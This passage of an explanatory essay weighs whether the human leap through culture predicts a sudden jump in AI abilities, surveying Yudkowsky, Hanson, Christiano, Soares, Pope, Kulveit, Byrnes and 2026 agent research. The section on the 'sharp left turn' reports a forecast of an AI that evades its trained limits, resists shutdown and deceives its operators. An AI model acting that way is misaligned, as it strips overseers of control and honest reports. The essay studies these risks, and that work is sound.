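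Yudkowsky also argues from the growth of the human brain, which uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation allowed it to do the same thinking with 19%. If extra thinking had been of little use, natural selection would have favored the energy saving and brains would have shrunk. They grew, so better algorithms must have made a larger brain more worthwhile. From the fourfold increase over about five million years, Yudkowsky concludes only that better thinking did not require a hundred times more hardware. The increase doesn't show how much thinking improves when a brain becomes four times larger. Difficult births may have limited the size of human heads in any case.

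Yudkowsky discusses two reasons evolution could still be a misleading guide. One is observer bias. People were always going to find themselves on a planet where intelligence had evolved, however unlikely that was, so the fact that it evolved here is little evidence of how hard it was. He imagines a crowd of lockpickers who each have five hours to open five locks, when every lock takes ten hours or more on average. A few will open all five by luck. They will have spent about as long on a ten-hour lock as on a hundred-hour one, so we couldn't tell from their times which was harder.

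By the same reasoning, any very unlikely steps in the evolution of intelligence should be spread fairly evenly over the history of life, hundreds of millions of years apart. The few million years between *Australopithecus* and modern humans are too short for one. Observer bias could therefore hide such a step somewhere before the first mice, but probably not between apes and people.

The other reason is that the problems that are hard for evolution are not always hard for engineers. Evolution has almost never produced a freely turning wheel, which engineers make easily. Yudkowsky expects every stage of intelligence to be easier for engineers than it was for evolution, because engineers can plan ahead, but some stages might be much easier and others only slightly. Engineers might need eighty years to match *Homo erectus* and another ninety to match modern humans, even though evolution covered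 the second stretch far more quickly than everything before it. Yudkowsky would be astonished by this, since the two brains have most of their parts in common. He assumes that engineers would build something like a *Homo erectus* brain on the way, but AI has not developed abilities in the order that evolution did. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, when no robot could get around a house as well as a mouse.

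### The case for culture

Most of this argument attributes the difference in power between humans and chimpanzees to a difference between their brains. Yudkowsky himself acknowledges the difficulty that humans also far outnumber chimpanzees and can talk. If numbers and language account for much of an achievement like the Moon landing, better brains explain less of it.

He replies first that chimpanzees that could transfer skills directly from one brain to another would probably still never understand linear algebra, so the benefits of culture depend on the kind of brain. His second reply is that people may have only begun to exploit shared knowledge, since they can't copy skills as AIs could. If speech had delivered nearly all the benefits of sharing knowledge, the printing press should not have made as much difference as it did. He admits, however, that the first 1% of knowledge-sharing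 might matter more than the other 99%.

To show how badly people pool their thinking, Yudkowsky describes a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov played against the world over the internet. More than fifty thousand people took part, and about five thousand voted on a typical move. The crowd played far better than its best members could have alone, but Kasparov still won after 62 moves. Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had been reading the crowd's discussions during the game, which he says substantially weakens the example.

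In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives individual brains much less credit, arguing that people without culturally inherited know-how are not much more capable than other apes. His evidence includes European explorers who died in places where local people lived well. Burke and Wills, stranded in central Australia in 1861, ate nardoo, a fern that the Aboriginal people there knew how to prepare safely. The explorers, though intelligent, did not work out how to do this in time.

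Hanson reached a similar view from economics, which he defended in a 2008 blog debate with Yudkowsky, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). He imagined a company, UberTool, that plans to use its tools to improve its tools, in private, until it can take over most industries. He compared it with the nearest real attempt, a team led by Douglas Engelbart in the 1960s that built computer tools to make itself better at building computer tools. The team invented the mouse and produced early versions of hypertext and video conferencing, but it never became radically more productive, even at improving its own tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson's explanation is that tools need thousands of small improvements as well as a few great ideas, and that the small improvements come from a large community of builders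 and users.

Yudkowsky answered that human brains succeeded where Engelbart failed partly because of how quickly the output of the process became an input to it. This reply is fair up to a point, since Engelbart's tools helped his engineers but didn't change their brains, whereas an AI's brain might change. But Hanson's point about small improvements would also apply to an AI if those improvements depend on many users trying a thing out in many places.

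### What the growth of the economy suggests

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), Hanson fitted curves to 54 estimates of world output over the past two million years. Nobody recorded output for most of that time, so the early figures are really guesses at how many people were alive. He found three long periods of steady growth, each more than a hundred times as fast as the one before. For comparison, he added the growth of the largest animal brains before humans appeared. His 2008 article in IEEE Spectrum, *Economics Of The Singularity*, gives rounder figures.

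| What was growing | Time to double (1998) | Time to double (2008) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest animal brains | 34 million years | – |
| Hunting economy | 224,000 years | about 250,000 years |
| Farming economy | 909 years | about 900 years |
| Industrial economy | 6.3 years | about 15 years |

In the 1998 figures, growth sped up about 150-fold with hunting, 250-fold with farming and 140-fold with industry. If there is a next economy and it follows this pattern, dividing 6.3 years by these factors gives it a doubling time of between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. The 2008 article forecasts a week to a month, but its own figures, a speed-up of 60 to 250 times from a doubling time of 15 years, give about three weeks to three months.

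The table fits the cultural explanation better than the one based on brains. The brains of human ancestors grew a great deal during the hunting period, yet the population doubled only about every quarter of a million years. The great speed-ups came with farming and industry, after brains had stopped growing. Hanson tentatively suggests that industry grew faster because networks of specialists spread knowledge better than farmers who passed seeds and tools to their neighbours. Someone who favours the brain explanation can reply that farming required a brain of a certain size. The table also doesn't refute Yudkowsky's point about reinvestment, because it includes no economy that could improve the brains running it.

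Explaining human success by culture is compatible with a fast takeoff, as Hanson's forecast shows. He expects the next speed-up to come from machines that can do most human mental work. These machines would not need to be smarter than people, because their owners could copy them in far less time than it takes to raise and educate a child. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree more about whether a single project could get far ahead of all the others. Hanson thinks this unlikely, because ideas leak. Farming and industry left competitors much closer together than earlier innovations had, which he attributes mainly to how easily people could learn one another's methods.

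The evidence for the pattern is thin. It rests on two or three transitions, and Hanson himself, in *Testing My Growth Model*, calls the data on foragers and early farmers "pretty poor". A commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity* doubts that we can learn more from elaborate statistics on such bad data than from plain argument. Recent growth does not support the pattern either. The 1998 curve has the world economy moving towards doubling every 6.3 years, but output has grown by roughly 3% a year since 2000, a rate that doubles it about every 23 years.

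### Apes, toddlers and toolkits

If human brains are more powerful all round, people should beat apes at every kind of problem. Small children should do much better than apes at learning from others, but no better at the rest, if human brains are specialised for culture. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested this on 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The children had been talking for about a year, but none could read or had been to school. Each child and ape did the same 16 tasks, which took three to five hours over several days. Ten tasks involved the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward, and six involved other individuals, such as following someone's gaze.

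| Share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Finding a reward from the noise it makes | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Solving a problem after watching a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Working out what someone was trying to do | 85% | 59% | 56% |

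The children did as well as the chimpanzees on physical tasks and scored twice as high on social ones. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have evolved special skills for taking part in culture, and that children then use those skills to learn everything else. But they allow that the human speciality may instead be understanding unseen causes, including other people's intentions, because the children also did better at three of the four tasks about physical causes.

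The result is less decisive than it looks. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children were toddlers with most of their mental growth ahead of them, so the children may well have the better brains for physical problems too. The tests may also be too crude to detect differences in general intelligence. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the same tests to 18 macaques and baboons and were surprised to find that they did about as well as apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for ravens. If monkeys and ravens can match chimpanzees, a tie between chimpanzees and children doesn't show that their general intelligence is equal. The large gap in learning from a demonstration is much harder to explain away, even though that task had only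 three trials.

We can't tell from brain size alone whether humans pulled ahead through better brains or through culture. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern people. African elephants have about three times as many neurons as humans, although nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement. Among living people, brain size correlates with IQ scores at only about 0.3, according to Yudkowsky, and childhood nutrition could account for some of that correlation.

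Comparing human groups of different sizes helps separate the effects of culture from those of brains, since the groups' brains are alike. In 2010 the anthropologists Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared the fishing gear of ten island societies in Oceania around the time Europeans first arrived. Hawaii, with about 275,000 people, had 71 kinds of tool, while Malekula, with about 1,100, had 13. A larger population has more ideas and is less likely to lose a skill when an expert dies. But ten societies make a small sample, and the pattern does not hold everywhere. Mark Collard and colleagues found in 2005 that among hunter-gatherers, the risk of food running out predicted the variety of tools better than population did.

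### How brains and culture may have driven each other

Large brains were expensive for human ancestors. Mothers needed a wider pelvis, babies were born helpless, and childhood became very long. *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner* notes that such fast and costly changes have led researchers to look for runaway processes, in which each change creates pressure for more of the same. One candidate is an arms race in outwitting rivals. The other is culture, and Henrich's version of it goes like this:

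1. A group builds up useful know-how, such as how to cook roots or track game.
2. Individuals who are better at learning it have more surviving children, so selection favours larger brains that learn well from others.
3. Larger brains can hold and add more know-how, which makes learning more valuable still.

The loop is hard to start because a brain built for learning from others wastes energy when others know nothing worth learning, and know-how can't build up without such brains. Henrich suggests that life on the ground helped human ancestors overcome this problem. It freed their hands for tools and made it easier to find tools that others had left behind. Predators forced them into larger groups, where there were more people to copy and more relatives to help feed slow-growing children. He admits this account is speculative.

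Orangutans provide some evidence for the second step. Sumatran orangutans are more sociable than Bornean ones, so they have long had more chances to learn from one another. In *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016) gave problems to both species in zoos, where living conditions were similar, and the Sumatrans solved them better. That is what one would expect if learning from others also selects for individuals who are good at solving problems alone. However, the study compared only two species, and the Sumatrans were also more cautious and less rough with the equipment, which might have helped.

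If brains and culture did drive each other, tests on living people can't show which came first. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* makes this point about children's talent for absorbing knowledge. Culture had about ten thousand generations to reshape human genes, so the talent could be a result of culture rather than what started it. The same could be true of the skill of the toddlers who did so well at copying a demonstration.

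A feedback loop between culture and brains is a closer precedent for AI than either alone, because culture (the software) made better brains (the hardware) worth having, and better brains improved culture. But the loop ran at the speed of genetic evolution, as did the spread of adults' ability to digest milk.

### Whether evolution was aiming at the same thing as AI developers

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, doubts that the gap between chimpanzees and humans is much evidence about AI, whatever caused it. In his 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds" he pointed out that evolution selected for leaving descendants, which chimpanzees do well, and not for the abilities that made humans powerful. Chimpanzees are bad at technology because evolution never selected them for it. Once selection began to favour human abilities, it could improve them quickly without any sudden leap.

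AI developers, by contrast, try to make their systems useful at every stage, so Christiano expects them to build quite useful systems well before human-level ones. He still expects growth to be fast by ordinary standards. He thinks the world economy will double over four years before it first doubles in one year, whereas a sudden leap would skip the slower doubling.

Developers might overlook something important, just as evolution went a long time without selecting for culture. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* asks whether people really will pursue every simple change that would make their AIs much more powerful. One reader replied in the comments that developers needn't be better at searching than evolution was, because they are searching for something different. Culture did little for an animal's fitness in the short run, so evolution didn't select for it. But culture is plainly useful,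 so people who judge AI by its usefulness would favour it.

That reply is convincing for abilities that customers notice, but weaker for an ability that becomes useful only later, such as building up knowledge over months of work. Developers measure usefulness through test scores and sales, so they could spend years neglecting an ability that improves neither but later proves very important.

When Yudkowsky and Christiano argued over the essay in 2021, Yudkowsky objected that evolution had also produced a slightly worse version of humans first, *Homo erectus*, and modern humans still pulled far ahead of everything else. But evolution hadn't selected *Homo erectus* for building civilisations either, so the example doesn't answer Christiano's point.

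The LessWrong writer berglund (2020) argues in *Refining the Evolutionary Analogy to AI* that human progress sped up mainly because improvement began to come from culture, which could carry knowledge accurately from one generation to the next, instead of from genes. A small increase in intelligence was not enough on its own. For AI to make a similar leap, the way it improves would have to change too. AI systems might, for example, repeatedly rewrite their own code, or share skills and coordinate at great speed.

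This gives forecasters something more specific to look for than rising intelligence. A model that beats its predecessor on a test by the usual margin, after the usual work by human engineers, is not evidence of a leap like the human one. AI also can't repeat the step from no culture to some culture, because models trained on human writing start with a large share of what people have learned. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope rejects any inference from human evolution to a sudden jump in AI. Anyone who still makes that inference needs to identify a change in AI that would do for machines what culture did for people.

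## What in AI development corresponds to genes and what to culture

Looking for such a change first requires deciding which parts of AI development correspond to genes and which to culture. Developers begin by writing code that sets a language model's structure and how it learns. They then train it on an enormous amount of text and other data, adjusting its weights in many small steps. Usually they freeze the weights before people use the model. It can still learn from its context window, the text it is processing, but it normally loses what it learned when the conversation ends.

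Writers on AI have matched these stages to biology in three main ways:

| | Training as evolution | Training as a lifetime | Designs as genes, data as culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic evolution | Training adjusts the weights | Researchers try out new code and training methods | People or AIs change code and chip designs |
| Learning in a lifetime | A finished model learns during use | Training adjusts the weights | A model applies its design and its data to problems |
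| Culture | Models pass on what they learned during use | One model's outputs help to train the next | Any data that saves later effort, such as papers, proofs and notes |
| Forecast | A sudden leap once models keep what they learn | No leap like the human one, because developers already keep what training produces | Several loops at once, including a fast one through the "genes" |

If training is like evolution, a finished model resembles a clever animal that dies without passing on what it learned, and AI has yet to make the leap that culture brought, whereas AI has had something like culture from the start if training is like a lifetime.

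### The sharp left turn

The best-known forecast from the first mapping is the "sharp left turn", which Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He expects that some team will eventually build an AI whose skills spread far beyond what it practised in training, to physics, bioengineering and psychology. Humans made a similar jump when they reached the Moon, even though natural selection had never favoured skill at rocket engineering.

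Soares also expects the AI's alignment, its tendency to do what its developers want, to fail to spread along with its skills. Evolution selected apes for passing on their genes, and it did so by giving them hunger and a liking for sex. When their human descendants became able to understand reproduction, they didn't adopt it as their goal. They kept the old appetites and invented condoms. Soares gives these reasons for expecting the same of AI:

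1. Many different tasks teach the same lessons about thinking accurately and planning well, so training pushes a model towards those lessons from all sides.
2. The lessons work for almost any goal, so nothing comparable pulls the model towards the goal its developers have in mind.
3. Almost any goal is easier to reach if nobody switches the system off. A capable system therefore has a reason to get around the limits that its developers trained into it.

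He imagines a company that trains its AIs in video games to let certain characters remove them from play. The training works, and the AIs also answer moral questions well. These results give the company false confidence, because after the left turn the same system tries to avoid shutdown and deceives its operators if that helps.

None of this requires recursive self-improvement. Soares points out that people left the other animals behind without being able to redesign their own minds.

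The ape example supports the first half of the forecast better than the second. A reader of a later post in this debate pointed out that humans have done extremely well at reproducing, with about eight billion people and at most 300,000 chimpanzees alive. Another replied that birth rates in industrial countries have fallen below the level that keeps a population steady. Both are right, and humans' success so far is little comfort if it came about while they were pursuing other things. But Soares acknowledges that AI developers, unlike natural selection, can watch for this problem and change how they train their systems. One of his readers added that any solution to alignment will have to use some difference between evolution and AI development. The human example can't show which proposals would fail unless someone works out which differences matter.

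### Pope's objection

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, accepts that human abilities leapt ahead of evolution. In his 2023 essay he traces the leap to a kind of waste that he does not find in AI development. Pope argues as follows:

1. The animals of one generation learn all their lives and together take many billions of learning steps.
2. When they die, nearly everything they learned dies with them. Only a slight change in the species' genes carries over.
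3. Human culture let each generation hand on part of what it had learned. Brains had always learned much faster than genes, so progress jumped once the lessons could pile up.
4. This was a one-time gain from ending the waste. Individual brains had been improving smoothly and did not suddenly become much better.
5. AI developers don't discard nearly all of the learning they pay for, so they have no equal store of wasted effort to recover.

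He estimates the size of the jump from a few round numbers. If a brain updates itself twice a second for a generation of 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time evolution makes one update to the genes. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn enters the shared culture, culture still gets 120,000 updates for each genetic one, so it advances roughly 100,000 times faster.

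The retained share is a guess, and the estimate is proportional to it. At one part in a billion, culture would be barely faster than genes. The estimate also treats a brain update and a generation of selection as equal steps. If each retained brain update is worth one bit, culture is 120,000 times faster than genes at the old speed limit of one bit per generation, but only 200 times faster at the newer limit of 600 bits. At the 0.03 bits per generation of Worden's electric fish, it is four million times faster. Pope also counts only one brain, although a whole population learns at once. Counting everyone would raise the figure, but not in proportion to the population, since most people spend their early years learning the same things. Perreault's measured ratios for artefacts, between about one and forty, are much lower than any of these, though they track size rather than knowledge.

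The figure of 100,000 therefore has little support, but Pope's argument requires only that the waste is large in animals and that AI has no comparable waste.

For AI, Pope points to how developers use their compute. Copying evolution would mean training millions of small models, deleting them all, and then slightly adjusting the code. Developers instead use most of their compute to train one large model, and they keep its weights. Researchers have tried methods that put one learning loop inside another. One of these, Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, used 10 to 40 times as much compute in the inner loop as in the outer one, but later researchers got nearly the same performance with most or all of the inner loop removed. Pope thinks it's implausible that anyone would find it efficient to give an inner loop thousands of times the resources of the outer one, let alone the billion times he attributes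 to evolution.

Developers usually train each new model from scratch, and each leading model uses far more compute than the last. If every model used ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models together would have used only about 11% as much as the newest, so reusing their training would save little compute.

Pope still thinks a fast takeoff is possible. AIs could speed up AI research or seek out new training data for themselves. He expects either to be less abrupt than the human leap and easier to prepare for, because researchers can already study small versions of both.

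### Did culture really end a waste?

In *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit disputes this history. He notes that animals pass on a good deal without genes. Parents teach by example, mothers send chemical signals to their young before birth, and beavers leave dams behind. In two regions of the monkey brain, about 10% of neurons respond both when a monkey performs an action and when it sees another perform it. Kulveit takes this as evidence that monkeys already had a high-capacity channel for copying their parents. If so, evolution was not leaving an enormous benefit unused, and something other than an increase in the channel's capacity must have set off the human leap.

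He himself suggests that culture acted as a second evolutionary search. At some point ideas began to spread from brain to brain faster than they died out, like an infection in an epidemic. Selection among ideas then led to the use of fire, language and the division of labour much faster than selection among genes could have.

Kulveit also imagines a world where reciting one exact string of 128 bits casts a spell that gives an ancestor 50% more surviving children. The ancestors could be capable of passing on the string long before anyone discovered it, and progress would jump once someone did. If human history was anything like this, it offers more support for sudden leaps in AI than Pope allows. Kulveit argues only that nobody knows enough about the cause of human progress to rule this out.

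A reader objected that without language, none of the animal channels can carry much general knowledge about the world. Kulveit replied that language is the kind of invention that could arrive suddenly and make many others possible. The objection still weakens his case, because being able to copy a hand movement doesn't let a monkey tell its young about last year's drought.

Timing is a problem for both accounts. Another reader noted that *Homo sapiens* appeared about 300,000 years ago but began farming only about 12,000 years ago, independently in six places. If the decisive change came with our species, it had little visible effect for most of that time. Compounding growth can look flat for a long time before it becomes steep, so the delay does not refute Pope, but it suggests that the "sudden" part of human history came long after people could learn well from one another.

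### How much the human case should count

In *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* (2023), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz objects to the words "no evidence". He argues that a sharp left turn in AI would seem less likely if civilisation had taken millions of years of steady gains and people consciously tried to leave as many descendants as possible, so the history that did happen must make it seem at least a little more likely.

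Pope's reply under the post puts the disagreement in terms of probability. How strongly evidence supports a theory depends on how much more likely the evidence is if the theory is true than if it is false. As Pope reads him, Soares thinks some general feature of learning systems causes leaps. The human leap would then be very strong evidence for that feature, because it was nearly certain if the feature exists and nearly impossible if it doesn't. Pope thinks the leap was nearly certain either way, because culture ended the waste, so it is no evidence for the feature.

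Kulveit's doubts matter here. If someone is 70% confident in Pope's explanation and thinks the leap would otherwise have needed Soares's general feature, the ratio is 1/0.7, or about 1.4. If they started with a 20% chance that such a feature exists, the human leap should raise their estimate to about 26%. With only 30% confidence in Pope's explanation, they should raise it to about 45%. Mowshowitz is right that the human case counts for something, but it counts for a lot only if one thinks Pope is probably wrong about the cause.

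Mowshowitz also thinks the two routes to a fast takeoff that Pope allows closely resemble the human leap. He compares AIs that improve AI to people working out how to teach other people, and AIs that gather their own training data to parents preparing lessons for their children. He asks why research would not speed up by orders of magnitude if an AI could do a human researcher's job at high speed and in many copies.

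Pope answers that a fast takeoff alone is not a sharp left turn, which also requires alignment methods to stop working when abilities jump. This is a fair point about Soares's forecast, but it leaves Pope with no objection to rapid progress itself. He has removed one argument for expecting rapid progress, so its likely speed has to be judged on evidence from AI itself.

### What models forget

Pope looked for waste in training, but much of it may occur afterwards. Kulveit noted that GPT-4 could follow an explanation of something new but retained none of it in a new chat. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this to a form of amnesia in which patients keep their old memories but can't form new ones. A context window of 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) holds about as much as a 300-page book. A model can pick up a new notation or writing style from a few examples in that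 window, but doing so doesn't change its weights.

So under the first mapping, AI resembles an animal species without culture. Nobody has measured how much useful learning is lost this way. The share is probably much smaller than in animals, because a model in a conversation relies mostly on what it learned in training, whereas a newborn animal has to learn nearly everything again. Developers have also begun to recover some of the lost learning. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, has updated one of its models from users' sessions as often as every five hours.

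Since Pope's essay, developers have begun training models to reason at length before they answer. A reader of the essay asked whether these long chains of reasoning amount to the inner learner that Pope had thought nobody would build. Another replied that training can use the contents of a chain to adjust the weights, while evolution depends only on how many offspring an animal left, whatever it experienced. The next chain also starts from a trained model, while each animal starts as a newborn. Both differences make the process more like continued learning within one life than like evolution.

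Researchers call the missing ability continual learning. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas predicted someone would solve it "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Late that year, Google DeepMind's report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) still listed it among the large open problems.

### Byrnes on learning without a teacher

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, thinks that Pope explains only part of how culture grows. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse: An opinionated review* (2025) he names three ingredients, which he also finds in genetic evolution:

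- people come up with ideas and pass them on;
- they select the better ones;
- they keep building on what they selected, with no fixed end.

Pope's account of culture deals mainly with passing ideas on. An AI that could do only this would still be useful, since it could keep up with human knowledge and add to it with a person's help. Byrnes expects that a group of AIs with all three could go as far beyond present knowledge as people have gone beyond that of ancient Egypt.

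His example is a group of mathematicians who spend a month locked in a building with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody gave them new data. An AI can do something similar if it has a perfect way to check its results. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, could teach itself chess because the rules determine the result of every game. Programs such as Lean can check formal mathematical proofs, but nobody has a program that can check a business plan or a military strategy.

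Pope described a general method in which a model produces many attempts, something scores them, and the model trains on the best. This works until the scores stop reflecting quality, which happens fairly soon in most fields. Byrnes answers that people have "discernment", a sense of whether an idea hangs together, and that it improves with practice even without known answers to check against. Mathematicians built their subject this way before proof checkers existed.

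When Byrnes wrote in January 2025, no AI had proved a long-standing conjecture by itself. AI systems have since proved major results, including the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about the limits of quantum computers, with a proof in Lean. These successes fit his scheme because they came in a field where proofs can be checked perfectly. But they also weaken it somewhat, because Lean can only check a proof, and the systems needed a good deal of discernment to choose which of countless approaches to try.

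Byrnes largely uses the second mapping, with AI code as the genome and training as a lifetime, but unlike Pope, he expects a sharp left turn. He imagines a designer called Ev who set up human brains 100,000 years ago and then went away. People have since transformed their lives without further help. Language models have improved quickly too, but their developers keep supplying new data and training methods. Byrnes expects the turn to come when the same code can keep learning for a long time without their help. The forecast therefore depends on whether AI can learn on its own rather than on the choice between the first two mappings.

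*A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* (2025) brings Pope's and Byrnes's positions closer by treating Ev's absence as the real danger. A process that learns for a long time without close feedback can drift from what its designer wanted, whether or not it involves generations that die. On this view, developers can reduce the risk by keeping feedback frequent, but that becomes harder as AIs take over more of the work and do it faster than people can check.

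### Three kinds of self-improvement

Genewein and colleagues divide recursive self-improvement into three kinds, each with a counterpart in human history.

**Genetic** self-improvement changes the instructions for building an AI: its code, training method and chip design. These determine how intelligent a system could become with ideal data and enough compute, and how efficiently it turns data and compute into ability.

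**Memetic** self-improvement works through data that saves effort later, such as a proof, a software tool or a page of notes. (A meme, in the original sense, is an idea that spreads by copying.) An AI can read the data when needed, or developers can train the next model on it. AlphaZero improved in the second way. It searched ahead to find better moves than its first guesses, then trained on the results. This improved its first guesses, which in turn improved the next search. AlphaZero became better than any human at chess, shogi and Go with its "genes" unchanged.

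**Cooperative** self-improvement comes from the division of labour. Specialists get more done with the same resources, and the group can use what it saves to support more members and specialities. According to the report, Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt for his food, even with every earlier physics book. Today's AI teams gain less from specialisation. Their members are often copies of one general model with different instructions, so much of the benefit comes from working in parallel.

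Genewein and colleagues point out that AIs, unlike humans, have "fine-grained and rapid access" to their genetic setup. Genetic improvement could therefore matter much more for AI than it has for people since *Homo sapiens* appeared.

The biggest flaw in the comparison is that an AI's "genes" include both training code, which a programmer can change in a minute, and chip designs, which are useless until a factory makes the chips. The division between genes and culture therefore no longer matches the division between slow and fast change, or between hardware and software. Someone who assumes that an AI's "genes" change as slowly as biological ones will badly underestimate how often its code can change.

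A developer can edit code quickly but may need a long, expensive training run to find out whether the edit helped. Genewein and colleagues expect experiments and chip manufacturing to hold back even very fast digital researchers. They also worry that self-improvement will stall if nobody can build tests that keep up with it. Byrnes makes a similar point about fields without a perfect judge.

Under the third mapping, the weights are hard to classify as either genes or culture. They come from training a design on data, so they are more like a brain after its upbringing, except that people can copy them.

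### What agents kept and shared in 2026

Many AI systems now work as agents, which carry out tasks in several steps using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. In 2026, researchers built several agents that keep what they learn, mostly by writing it down instead of changing their weights.

*SimSkill* (2026) presents an agent that works with a traffic simulator. It keeps complete records of its attempts, turns them into reusable instructions and programs, and writes linked pages about the subject. Other language models can use these files too, which makes this a simple form of Lamarckian inheritance.

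*WikiSkill* (2026) adds a form of selection. In its system, one program gathers lessons from past attempts into a knowledge base and another proposes new skills. If a new skill lowers the agent's scores, the system goes back to the old version but keeps the knowledge base, so even a failed attempt can inform the next proposal. *Multi-Agent Transactive Memory* (2026) extends the idea to a population, in which some agents leave records of their work in a common store and others look there for help.

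These systems have Byrnes's first two ingredients, at least where a score can stand in for discernment. Evidence for open-ended accumulation is weaker. In *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems*, Jones and Hauert (2026) studied groups of three agents whose only memory between turns was their messages and a shared text store that steadily decayed. Without being told to, the agents cooperated. They also found ways to manage the store and wrote elaborate, changing texts. They had to rewrite the texts to preserve them, much as people have to retell a story, but richer texts do not necessarily mean that the agents became more capable.

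*GlossoGen* (2026) comes closer. Its agents invented languages and passed some of them on to new agents, including agents that could not have built such a language alone. The paper concludes that current models have the ingredients for cumulative culture. In *TerraLingua* (2026), simulated societies of agents built on earlier creations and set up institutions, but only when scarcity, limits on the agents' thinking and shared records reinforced one another. Otherwise the societies collapsed or stopped developing. Making the agents more intelligent or creative was not enough. This resembles the cultural explanation of human success, although people designed these small worlds and could choose conditions that favoured this result.

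*What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of the field, counts a change to the way a system improves itself as recursive only if the system keeps it and uses it to produce later successors. Keeping knowledge is therefore not enough by itself to make improvement recursive. An agent that writes better traffic instructions gets better at traffic, but it might get better at improving if it rewrote its own method for finding improvements. The survey's examples include STOP, a program that edits its own code-improving program.

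Researchers also disagree about how much an AI can learn from written notes. In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), Byrnes proposes training a model on text with all linear algebra removed, then giving it linear algebra textbooks to read in its context window. He predicts that the model could not go on to make progress in the subject, because each idea depends on earlier ones and the model has only a limited number of processing steps to make sense of them before it writes its next word. Notes to itself would not help, because it would have to read them with the same unchanged weights. A human student's brain changes as she studies, so after some weeks the book starts to make sense.

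One critic replied that a model might learn to write notes suited to how it reads, so that each note made the next idea easier to grasp. The critic also doubted that AI research needs many ideas as new as linear algebra would be to that model, since today's models already know the relevant mathematics and computer science. Nobody has run the experiment. If Byrnes is right, AIs will be able to use shared files to spread skills built from ideas they already have, but they will need weights that change as they work to sustain a culture that keeps producing new ideas.

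The two routes also differ in how well people can supervise them. Anyone can open a skill file like *SimSkill*'s and correct it, while changes to weights are much harder to interpret. Stephanie Chan of Google DeepMind warns in her talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) that many methods for testing and aligning AI assume a model that stays fixed. If a model keeps learning after release, a safety test describes the model only as it was on the day of the test. But written culture has risks too. *GlossoGen*'s results suggest that a few strong agents could corrupt how a larger group of weaker ones communicates.

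## How directed redesign differs from natural selection

Natural selection works with random mutations, and it can't pass on what an animal has learned. An AI that redesigns AI could make changes for a reason and pass on what it had learned. It could also copy a useful part from a system it doesn't descend from.

Bacteria already copy this way, taking in working genes from other species instead of relying on a lucky mutation. An article in Stuff compares this to an AI that predicts which ability it needs, finds code for it and adds that code to itself. Nobody has measured how much time this would save. The closest thing to an estimate is MacKay's model of how sex speeds up evolution. Worden's objection to that model applies here too, because a borrowed part helps only if it works with everything around it. Programmers write much of their code for reuse in other programs, but a trained model's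 weights are far more interdependent, so copying will probably speed up changes to code more than changes to weights.

Two mathematical papers from 2026 deal more exactly with designed changes and inherited learning, though neither lets one lineage copy from another.

### Three speeds on one problem

Lo and Zhao compare natural selection with its faster rivals on a single small problem. Suppose each of a plant's seeds is suited either to a wet year or to a dry one. Seeds that suit the year leave many offspring and the rest leave none. If a lineage produces only wet-year seeds, the first dry year wipes it out. In the long run, a lineage grows fastest when its share of wet-year seeds, *f*, equals the chance of a wet year, *p*. Any other mix costs it some growth in an average generation:

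regret = *p* log(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) log[(1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*)]

Lo and Zhao call this growth regret. Hledík and colleagues used the same formula for stored information, but with base-2 logarithms instead of natural ones.

Suppose the climate then changes permanently, raising the chance of a wet year from 0.5 to 0.8. Most plants still produce an even mix of seeds, but a small minority happens to produce the new best mix. The majority's regret, which Lo and Zhao write as Δ, is 0.193, meaning that it falls behind the minority by about 18% per generation.

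Under Darwinian evolution, each lineage keeps its inherited mix, so the population adapts only as the minority takes over. Once the minority is common, the population's distance from the best mix shrinks by about 18% per generation. Near the best mix, regret is proportional to the square of that distance, so regret falls at a rate of 2Δ, or 0.39 per generation.

Under Lamarckian evolution, individuals also learn, and their offspring inherit what they learned. Each generation closes a fixed share λ of the remaining distance. If λ is 0.3, 70% of the distance and 49% of the regret remain after one generation. Regret falls exponentially at a rate of −2 log(1 − λ) per generation, which is 0.71 in this example.

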